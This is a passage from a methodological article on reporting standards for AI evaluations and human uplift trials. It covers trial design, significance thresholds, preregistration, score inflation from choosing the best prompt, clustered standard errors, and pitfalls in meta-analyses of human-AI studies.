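Any gain from AI is relative to what the comparison group could use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. Hong and colleagues include a table of what they allowed and why. Their internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The team blocked email, messaging and all known AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Blocking AI helps separate its effect from that of the internet, but the trial therefore measured what AI adds to an internet without AI, and many people now see AI summaries whenever they search.

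Participants may use AI tools even when these are blocked, so a report should give the number of known violations and explain how the team looked for them. A count of zero means little if nobody checked. In this trial, the team supplied participants' laptops and phones and used software to record their activity. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI in up to a quarter of sessions, and excluding them changed no conclusion. Neither method would catch someone who broke the rules by asking a chatbot for help at home and then denied it. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

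Use within the AI group matters just as much. The usual main analysis compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they complied, because this preserves the benefit of random assignment. It measures the effect of offering AI. If researchers also know who used it, they can estimate the effect of using it:

effect of use = difference between the groups' results ÷ difference in the share who used AI

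If the AI group's success rate is 6 percentage points higher, and 70% of that group used AI compared with 10% of the other group, the estimated effect of use is 6 ÷ (0.7 − 0.1), or 10 percentage points. This applies to people who use AI when they are assigned it and not otherwise. It assumes that the assignment affects results only through AI use and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. It also requires a sensible definition of "used AI", because asking one question in eight weeks is a very different treatment from daily use.

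In the biology trial, AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Hong and colleagues chart each participant's total and report an average of 23 prompts a day. People who used AI more did not do significantly better on the one task where the team tested this. That comparison is weak evidence about the value of AI, because participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

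The paper's "per-protocol" results cover the 128 participants who, broadly, attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Participants also had to engage with their assigned resources at least once, but a single web search or training event was enough, so the definition selects for attendance rather than use of the AI. On one task, 79.7% of the AI group's regular attenders succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group's. Readers could easily mistake this difference for the benefit to people who really used the AI.

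One easily quoted figure has a similar problem. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in a post for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. But according to a note to a chart in the paper, the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the team could not export files from Claude. Someone who uploaded images only to Claude would be counted as never having uploaded one, so the true share could be lower.

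The models also changed during the trial. The AI group started on 26 June with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. It got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, for about the last 12 sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. In its post, METR says that four frontier models launched during the trial but does not name them. Some may have come from companies whose models the team had blocked.

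Because Hong and colleagues give the dates, readers can see that the result mostly describes the earlier models. The paper also charts when participants completed each task, which shows roughly how many successes came after each addition. Silent changes to the models are harder to trace because the paper identifies most models by series, not by dated version. One caption also slightly misdates GPT-5's arrival, placing it in week 5, although it arrived on 7 August, six weeks after the start.

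The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, so the trial is more informative about what the models could do than about the products on sale at the time.

A trial needs to describe participants' prior skill with AI separately from their subject knowledge, because a novice in biology may be an expert in prompting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes two groups of biology novices, with 10 and 47 members, some of whom had experience testing language models or writing prompts. These participants might get more out of AI than other novices. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of general AI training before assigning them to groups. However, one sentence in their paper describes the AI condition as "access to LLMs with LLM training", which suggests that the other group was not trained.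 If that were true, the trial would have tested the combined effect of AI and training.

Another weakness is that participants filled in the baseline surveys in the fifth session, when the AI group had already been using AI for several days. The guidelines call for collecting this data before assignment, since answers about how useful AI is could otherwise reflect the assignment itself. Readers can judge this problem only because the paper reports the session number. The delay probably did little harm here, because the two groups' average attitudes to AI were almost identical (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5).

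Spillover occurs when one participant's treatment affects another's results, for example when someone with AI passes on a useful tip. The two groups worked in separate rooms and could not message anyone during sessions. They could still have talked outside sessions, especially as the team recruited partly through local universities. Any such report could usefully include the number of participants who knew someone in the other group.

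People know whether they have a chatbot, so the participants could not be blind to their assignment. Hong and colleagues hid the assignments from the investigators, the analysts and all of the staff except two coordinators. The coordinators collected the participants' work under code names and mixed the two groups' work before anyone assessed it. This reduces bias in the grading, but the participants' motivation can still bias the result. People without AI may give up, which exaggerates its benefit, or work harder to prove that they don't need it, which hides the benefit. In a trial that found no significant effect, the second possibility is the greater concern. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence against it.

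### Should a new claim need p < 0.005?

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. It allows a looser one for direct repeats of earlier studies and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. If the engineers' two scores in the invented study had a correlation of 0.5, its p-value would be about 0.02, which is significant at the 0.05 threshold but not at 0.005.

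The proposal comes from a 2017 paper by Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors. Its main aim is to reduce the share of published findings that are false. Let *φ* be the share of tested effects that do not exist, *α* the threshold, and 1 − *β* the chance of detecting a real effect, known as power. The share of positive results that are false is then

*αφ* / [*αφ* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *φ*)].

Suppose nine out of ten effects that researchers test do not exist, and power is 80%. Then 36% of positive results are false with a threshold of 0.05, compared with about 5% with a threshold of 0.005. Benjamin and his co-authors also found that in psychology and experimental economics, results with p below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes this argument but objects that it treats the probability that a hypothesis is true as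 if it were better than a test's error rate. *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) reaches almost the same threshold, 0.0056, with a different argument.

The stricter threshold requires a 70% larger sample to keep 80% power, according to *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023). If a team keeps its original sample, power falls to about 50%, so it misses about half of the real effects it was designed to find. *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018) models the effect on a whole field and estimates that published results would be 16% to 163% more likely to be true, but the number of breakthrough discoveries would fall by 56% to 80%.

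A lower threshold may also fail to deliver its promised benefits. Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, argues that the benefits almost vanish once the calculation includes p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The size of the loss depends on how researchers respond to the stricter rule. If they run 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% at 0.05 to 10% at 0.005, but they might respond by trying more analyses. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) rejects thresholds and recommends treating the p-value as one piece of evidence among many. The guidelines also draw on this view, since they call for exact p-values and for labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant".

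Sample size is a serious obstacle for uplift studies. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 200 people at a significance threshold of 0.05 and about 330 at 0.005, while the median study in the interviews had 110. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, using a threshold of 0.05 and a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that AI helps. At 0.005, the same test would have needed about 130 per group for the same power. The trial already cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

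A strict threshold makes most sense for a company that wants to advertise a benefit, because a false positive would mislead its customers. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, a false negative may do more harm, and a stricter threshold makes false negatives more common. The biology trial had little power to detect effects even at 0.05, because so few people finished the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. A developer could not treat this result as proof of safety, because the interval includes AI more than doubling the completion rate.

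## What must a report say about plans, exclusions and statistics?

Readers can take a p-value or a confidence interval at face value only if the researchers would have reported the same analysis whatever the result. Suppose the team in the invented study measured faults found, false alarms, working time, confidence and satisfaction for its 24 engineers. If explanations affected none of these and the five results were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The six-point gain in faults found is weaker evidence if it was the one success out of five, and stronger if the team had named faults found as the main measure before the first session.

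A report should list every outcome the team measured and identify those it had chosen as primary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares AI models' answers with and without web search, does this for its statistical tests. It corrects the primary tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others exploratory, with uncorrected p-values.

### Plans and deviations

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why psychologists adopted it. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting,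 although researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

Selective reporting is especially easy in experiments on AI models, where another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. The versions differed in the model, system prompt, questions and other reasonable choices. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could also pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a check on robustness.

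Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the full prompts, the exact model and how refusals are handled. It also covers how many prompts the team tried in pilot runs, which models it tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know if the team kept the last one because it gave the expected answer.

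A timestamp on a plan shows when the team filed it, but not which results the team had already seen, because anyone can run an experiment on a released model in private and register it afterwards. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a file with a digital fingerprint, so that any later edit would be visible. If the researchers find a flaw in the plan, they leave the original in place. These measures would not reveal an earlier private run.

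Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose avoiding this by registering a plan and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested the idea on 20 models with 11 set-ups and two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one task, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all human. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other.

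The second figure may overstate how well the method works. The models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and a set-up counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so some false effects may have disappeared only because a chance result did not recur. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately and also tried others. More than a quarter of the false effects remained after they applied the method, and it cannot help a developer who has to report on one particular model.

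Plans often change for good reasons, so a report should put the plan and the actual study side by side. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what AI models leave out of medical answers, has a table that does this for each hypothesis. The researchers had planned to use no system prompt but added "You are a helpful AI assistant." They ran GPT-5.2 at its default temperature instead of the planned one, and added an overall test to the planned tests of individual models. Readers can ignore the extra test. A report should also explain each change and state whether the team had seen any results by then. If the invented team had planned for 30 engineers and stopped at 24, it might have stopped because it ran out of money or because it had just seen a significant result.

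### How choosing the best set-up inflates a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with any of ten equally good prompts, and a tester tries each prompt on a different random set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so a tester who reports only that score can expect to report about 86%. With 27 prompts, the expected best score is about 88%.

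The inflation is smaller if every prompt gets the same 100 questions, because an easy set raises all the scores together. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the best of ten scores averages about 84%.

Developers can select among models in the same way. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few developers could privately test many variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The variants presumably differed in quality, so the best score would not have been pure luck. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer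 can test at once, for example to three.

Testers often have good reasons to try many set-ups, since a poor prompt can hide what a model can do. They can avoid inflating the score by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and scoring it on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Nobody should look at those remaining questions during tuning.

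Using some questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave 40 to 60 for the final test, and a score of 80% would then have a margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) of 10 to 12 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning. Whatever the split, the report should state how many set-ups the testers tried, how widely the scores varied, and whether the final score comes from fresh questions.

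### Participants and runs that drop out

CONSORT's participant flow diagram shows how many people a trial lost at each stage and why. The invented abstract mentions 24 engineers, but perhaps 27 took part and the team excluded three for rushing. If those three scored on average 15 points lower with explanations than without, the gain among all 27 was only 3.7 points.

The same kind of count is useful when the units are not people. In their accepted manuscript, Miske and colleagues start with 600 papers, of which 183 had usable data. Analysts began work on 165, completed at least one attempt for 148, and produced results the team could assess for 145. They started on seven papers but found the materials inadequate, and the team counted these as failures. Leaving them out could have raised the share of papers that were at least approximately reproducible from 72% to about 76%.

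A flow diagram for an AI test could track runs instead of people. The table shows the counts for a hypothetical test in which a model gets each of 200 questions once.

| Stage | Runs | What the report should add |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 200 | How the testers chose the questions, and how many they removed beforehand |
| Failed for technical reasons | 3 | The causes, and the rule for trying again |
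| Refused | 17 | How the testers recognised a refusal |
| Excluded | 5 | The reasons, and whether the person who decided knew the score |
| Scored | 175 | The number correct, here 140 |

The model got 80% of the scored runs right. Its score falls to 73% if refusals count as wrong, and to 70% if the total includes every run that started. Readers can calculate whichever figure they need from the full table.

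Testers need a rule for repeating runs, because rerunning a question whenever the answer looks odd gives the model a second chance. In the preregistration template from Thomas and colleagues, researchers define an invalid answer and state how they will handle one, such as by rerunning the question once with identical settings. They also state what rate of invalid answers would make them abandon a model.

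Exclusions can bias a score even when each one is justified. If testers look for mistakes in the answer key only among the questions a model got wrong, every correction will help the model. They should check some of its correct answers too, or at least report that they did not. Testers can also leave out whole runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Testers should apply the label before they see the score, because otherwise they could label a final run as debugging if they disliked the result.

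### The statistics for each type of study

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. It is often a person or a question, even when the data contain many answers for each. The table gives a minimum for the five types of study.

| Type of study | Statistics to report | Usual unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | Questions, runs per question, mean score and interval; for two models, the difference and its interval | Question, or group of related questions |
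| Human evaluation of AI output | Outputs, raters, ratings per output, mean and standard deviation for each system, agreement | Output, with raters as a second source of variation |
| Red-team exercise | Testers, attempts, successes, and an interval for the success rate | Tester, or independent attempt |
| Human-factors experiment | People, mean and standard deviation in each condition; if everyone worked in both, the standard deviation of each person's change | Person |
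| Human uplift study | People assigned and analysed in each group, mean and standard deviation or number of successes, difference and interval | Whatever the researchers randomised, such as a person or a team |

A confidence interval matters even when the observed rate is zero. If 30 independent attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Reports also need to label their measures of spread. In the invented study, the standard deviation of 12 describes how much the engineers' scores vary. The standard error of each mean is 12 / √24, or about 2.4, and describes how precisely the study measured that mean. An error bar could show either. Authors should state which one they used, how they calculated it and what source of variation it covers, according to a conference checklist reprinted in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*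 (2026).

Because the same engineers worked in both conditions, the precision of the six-point gain depends on how consistently they improved. If their scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. With no correlation, it runs from −1.2 to 13.2 and includes zero. The means and standard deviations are the same in both cases, so the report must also give the interval or the correlation.

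For AI tests, ISED calls for confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. That description is slightly too optimistic, because the interval is an estimate of the model's true accuracy. A second test would have its own sampling error, so its score would fall outside the interval more than 5% of the time.

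ISED also warns that a second model with a score of 87 may not be better, because the two intervals overlap. That is right in this case, since even if the second model solved the same 83 questions as the first model and four more, a standard test on those four would give a p-value of 0.125. But overlapping intervals do not always mean there is no clear difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes two fictional models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 questions. Their separate intervals overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Miller calculates this interval from the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Reports that compare models should use this method.

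### When 1,000 answers are not 1,000 observations

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 80% of the 1,000 answers right. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

A model that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again, so the margin of error must account for the correlation between repeated answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the survey statistician Kish's formula for this adjustment, the design effect. With *n* answers per question and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same question, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. For 10 answers to each of 100 questions and a *ρ* of 0.6, this factor is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 6.4. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 6.4, from about 2.5 to about 6.3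 points, and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to only about 156 independent ones.

Testers don't need to estimate the correlation. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. The example also shows that repeated runs can add little precision. One run per question gives a margin of error of 7.8 points, ten runs give 6.3, and infinitely many would give 6.1. Asking 200 different questions once each would give 5.5, with a fifth as many answers as the ten runs.

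Different questions can be related too. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. A report should give the number of passages as well as the number of questions. In the invented study, the 24 engineers each looked for 20 faults per condition, so the 480 results in each condition come from only 24 independent people.

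Conclusions about models in general have a similar problem, because each model counts as a single observation. *GYROval* reports that standard methods applied to panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8–12% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

The margin of 6.3 points answers one particular question: how well would the model do on other questions like these? Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call this generalized accuracy. Their report, published in February as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. For benchmark accuracy, it doesn't matter that another set might have been harder. The only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency on each question, so the margin in the example is

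1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The naive margin of 2.5 points is therefore too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy. NIST points out in its summary that two models can differ significantly in the former but not in the latter. A company that wants a model to handle 100 fixed requests needs to know its benchmark accuracy. A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs to report generalized accuracy and also argue that the questions are representative, because a margin of error doesn't account for bias in how they were selected.

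Keller and colleagues also tested a generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. This method estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. It usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions, which a report should state. It can also distinguish differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both logical-fallacy and table reasoning tasks, but their answers to the same question were less consistent on the logical-fallacy tasks.

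### Data, code and logs

Anyone with the data can check these calculations. Having the analysis code as well helps even more with exact matches than with the approximate ones described earlier. Miske and colleagues reproduced the results exactly for 75% of papers with shared data and code, 43% with data alone, and 11% with rebuilt datasets. For 63% of the papers with both, the analysts had to do little more than run the code. The papers date from 2009 to 2018, so newer ones may be more reproducible. Results were also more reproducible in journals that required data sharing, though those journals may differ in other ways.

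Sharing data and code lets other people find errors but does not prevent them. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require such sharing. It also found that under other reasonable analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the original size. Robustness was unrelated to whether data were available.

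Code alone is often not enough to reproduce an AI test, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since the test was run. In that case, the logs are the raw data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep every input and output, including those of an AI grader, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Princeton University researchers also want reports to show how much each task's results vary between runs.

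The most useful file to publish, where it is safe to do so, has one row for each run of each question, with the score, any group the question belongs to, and the reason for any exclusion. Readers can use it to recalculate the margins of error, compare two models question by question, or count refusals differently.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes between disclosing whether data and code are available, sharing them, and having an independent party confirm that the code produces the reported results. Stating that data are "available on request" is only disclosure, and the ReproHum team found that requests often fail.

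## What goes wrong when incompletely reported studies are combined?

Reviewers who combine studies usually have to work from the published papers, because few teams share their data. A detail missing from a paper can therefore compromise every step of the review. In a meta-analysis, the statistical form of evidence synthesis, reviewers first decide which studies are eligible. They then extract the numbers, convert them to a common effect size and give more weight to the more precise results. They also look for moderators, which are features of the studies (such as participants' expertise) that may explain why results differ. Finally, they rate each study's risk of bias and their certainty in the overall evidence.

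### Studies that drop out

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. An experiment was eligible only if it had results for people alone, AI alone and the combination, and its paper gave the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition, or enough information to calculate the standard deviation. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone.

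Most of the rejected papers were presumably on other topics. But the team also excluded relevant experiments because the papers lacked a necessary number and the authors did not reply when asked for it.

Knowing how accurate the AI is alone can reverse the conclusion drawn from a result. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI's help raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, the AI's help produced a smaller gain, from 81% to 90%. But the AI alone scored 73% on both tasks, so it did better without people on the hotel reviews, while on the birds the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review could not include the invented study of 24 engineers, because that study has no score for an AI that looks for the faults by itself.

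Two years later, the same researchers relaxed this rule in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find and read the studies and extract the results. To be included, an experiment needs scores only for people alone and for people working with AI. The October 2026 run contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 (9%) come with a score for AI alone. As a result, the average gain over people alone (0.53) is based on 451 experiments, while the average shortfall against the better of people alone or AI alone (0.35) is based on 54, which may differ systematically from the rest. In some of the other experiments, the researchers probably never tested AI alone, which is a matter of how the study was conducted rather than reported. In others, they may have measured its score but not reported it.

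The same problem has occurred in research on robots. As an example of what happens when papers report too little data, Bagchi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human-robot interaction that found 121 relevant studies but could use only 26.

Readers often find it hard to tell how many studies a synthesis excluded because of poor reporting. The agents in *AutoAnalysis* judged 2,403 papers promising from their abstracts and kept 420 after looking for the full texts. They recorded a reason for each rejection, but the text of the paper gives only the totals. Of the 1,983 rejected papers, some were presumably unsuitable, some were unavailable, and some lacked only a standard deviation. A count for each reason would help show whether the field runs few good experiments or runs many and reports them badly.

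Leaving out incompletely reported studies matters most if their results differ from the others. Suppose 40 studies address a question, 30 report enough numbers to use, and those 30 have an average effect of 0.5. If the other ten found no effect and every study counts equally, the average across all 40 is 0.375. This pattern is plausible because a team may print full figures for a success but only the words "no significant difference" for a failure. In both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. Selective publication or reporting would produce this result, but the smaller experiments may also have studied tasks on which AI helps more.

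### Recovering a standard deviation

Reviewers usually need a standard deviation (SD) to calculate an effect size. Many papers omit the SD but report another number from which reviewers can calculate it. The table gives three formulas for doing this, where SE is the standard error and *n* is the number of people. The first two come from *Analysing continuous data* (2021), a handout from Cochrane, which sets the methods for many health reviews. The third comes from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford.

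| What the paper gives | Standard deviation of the scores | When the formula fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one condition's mean | SE × √*n* | The number is really an SD, or the standard error of a difference |
| 95% confidence interval for one condition's mean | √*n* × (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92 | The sample is small, or the interval is lopsided |
| Standard error of the difference between two separate groups | SE / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) | The same people worked in both conditions |

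For a 90% interval, the divisor in the second formula is 3.29, and for a 99% interval it is 5.15.

In the invented study, the standard error of each mean is 2.45. Multiplying it by √24 gives back the standard deviation of 12.

The divisor of 3.92 in the second formula is meant for samples of more than 100, so it needs adjusting here. With 24 people, a 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of 1.96, so the right divisor is 4.14. The interval for the engineers' mean score with explanations runs from 56.9 to 67.1. Dividing by 3.92 would give an SD of 12.7, and dividing by 4.14 gives about 12. This error is small, but applying the formula to a lopsided interval can cause a larger one. Researchers often get lopsided intervals when they analyse working times on a logarithmic scale, and this formula can't convert the width of such an interval into an SD.

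Mislabelled numbers do far more damage. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists confusing standard deviations with standard errors among the most common errors in meta-analyses. If a reviewer mistook the standard error of 2.45 for a standard deviation, the effect size would come out as 6 / 2.45, or about 2.4, instead of 0.5. The mistake multiplies the effect by √*n*, so it is worst in the largest studies, which also tend to get the most weight. CEBM's *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis* suggests comparing a doubtful number with the standard deviations and standard errors of other studies. This works well when the studies use the same scale, but less well when each team has invented its own test.

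The third formula gives the wrong SD when a reviewer applies it to a study in which everyone worked in both conditions. If the engineers' two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their average gain would be 1.55, and the formula would convert it to an SD of 5.4. The effect size would then be 1.1, more than twice its real value.

When a paper shows its results only in a chart, reviewers can estimate the numbers from the chart. Vaccaro and colleagues first asked the authors for the numbers and used plot-reading software if they got no answer. They then repeated the 2024 analysis without any estimated values. The shortfall against the better of people and AI changed from 0.23 to 0.21, and the gain over people alone stayed at 0.64. The estimates therefore had little effect on the results, but this check can't show how experiments with no recoverable numbers would have changed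 them.

### A correlation that nobody reported

The invented study's effect size is *d* = 6 / 12 = 0.5, but its weight depends on the unreported correlation *r* between each engineer's two scores. When the same *n* people work in both conditions, the variance of *d* is approximately

(1/*n* + *d*²/2*n*) × 2(1 − *r*).

With *n* = 24 and *d* = 0.5, the first bracket is 0.047. The rest depends on *r*.

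| Correlation | Variance | 95% interval for *d* | Weight (1 / variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.04 to 1.04 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 53 |

A higher correlation makes the estimate more precise, as it did with the interval for the six-point gain. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval clearly excludes zero, and the study gets four times the weight it would get with a correlation of 0.2.

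Suppose a reviewer combines the invented study with one other, which found no effect and has a weight of 27. The pooled effect is 0.17 if the reviewer assumes a correlation of 0.2, and 0.33 if the reviewer assumes 0.8, although neither study's results have changed.

The weights differ this much only if the reviewer assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Most reviewers of human-AI studies instead use a random-effects model, which adds the variance between true effects to each study's own variance. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the between-study variance at 0.40 for gains over people alone. Adding 0.40 to 0.075 and to 0.019 gives 0.475 and 0.419, so the higher correlation gives the invented study only about 13% more weight. In a field with such varied results, a wrong guess about *r* will rarely change the pooled average, though it still matters to anyone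 who wants to know whether this particular study found an effect.

A reviewer can sometimes work out the correlation. If both conditions have the same SD, *s*, and the SD of the individual gains is *s*_gain, then

*r* = 1 − *s*_gain² / 2*s*².

Suppose the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 11.1 points for the average gain. Dividing its width by 4.14 gives a standard error of 2.46. Multiplying that by √24 gives an SD of about 12 for the gains, so *r* is about 0.5. Even if the paper gave only "*p* < 0.05" from a standard paired test, that would still show that *r* was at least 0.3, because the six-point gain could not otherwise be significant.

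A reported effect size can also mislead, because some researchers divide the average gain by the SD of the scores and others by the SD of the gains. With a correlation of 0.8, the second method gives the invented study an effect of 0.79 instead of 0.5, and with a correlation of 0.2 it gives 0.40. A paper that reports only "*d* = 0.79" could have used either method, so it should name the SD it used.

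The number of tasks per person also affects the effect size. Experiments in the 2024 review measured each person's accuracy on anywhere from 15 to 500 images. A short test makes individual scores noisier, which increases their SD and shrinks the effect size even if the AI helps just as much. The review's model weighted results by how much they varied between participants but did not account for this separate source of error. To correct for it, reviewers need to know how many tasks each person completed.

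### Moderators that reviewers can't code

An average effect is of limited use when results vary widely. A company that employs experienced engineers wants results from studies of experienced engineers, and a reviewer can identify those studies only if the papers describe their participants.

A reviewer who needs several details from each study can lose most of the studies, even when each detail is usually reported. Suppose a reviewer has 40 studies and wants to examine three moderators: participants' expertise, the AI's error rate and the time limit. If each paper reports each detail with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, about 28 studies will report any one detail, but only about 14 (40 × 0.7³) will report all three. In practice, careful authors tend to report everything and careless ones very little, which would raise that number. With 28 papers reporting each detail, the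 number reporting all three could range from four, if no paper omitted more than one detail, to 28, if the same papers reported all of them.

Reviewers can avoid the problem by testing one moderator at a time, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in *AutoAnalysis*. Each test includes every study that reports that moderator. But if most studies of experts also gave people more time, the benefit of the extra time will look like a benefit of expertise when expertise is tested alone. Separating the two requires studies that report both. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat their moderator results as ideas for new experiments.

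The two reviews also differ on explanations, the subject of the invented study. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its output and those in which it didn't. The average gains over people alone were 0.62 and 0.65. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with explanations showed larger gains (*p* = 0.002). One possible reason is that the newer review covers generative AI, whose explanations may be more useful than those of the mostly traditional systems in the older review. The newer result could also come from other features of those experiments, or from testing many moderators without correcting for multiple comparisons.

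How reviewers code missing information may also contribute. The 2024 review classified all 370 effect sizes as having an explanation or not, so either every paper reported this or some that didn't were counted as "no". *AutoAnalysis* left out effect sizes when the paper didn't make this clear. Leaving them out shrinks the sample, but counting them as "no" can hide a real difference. Suppose the true average gain is 0.6 with explanations and 0.3 without, and 30 of the 100 studies coded "no" actually had explanations. The average for that group rises to 0.39, and the apparent benefit of explanations falls from 0.3 to 0.21.

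Some moderators are reported too poorly to test. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, uplift studies often omit the model version, prompts, settings, interface and checks on compliance, or describe them too briefly. Without the model version, a reviewer cannot tell whether AI assistance is becoming more useful as models improve. The year of publication is a poor substitute because two papers from the same year can describe models released two years apart.

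### Does silence mean that the researchers skipped a step?

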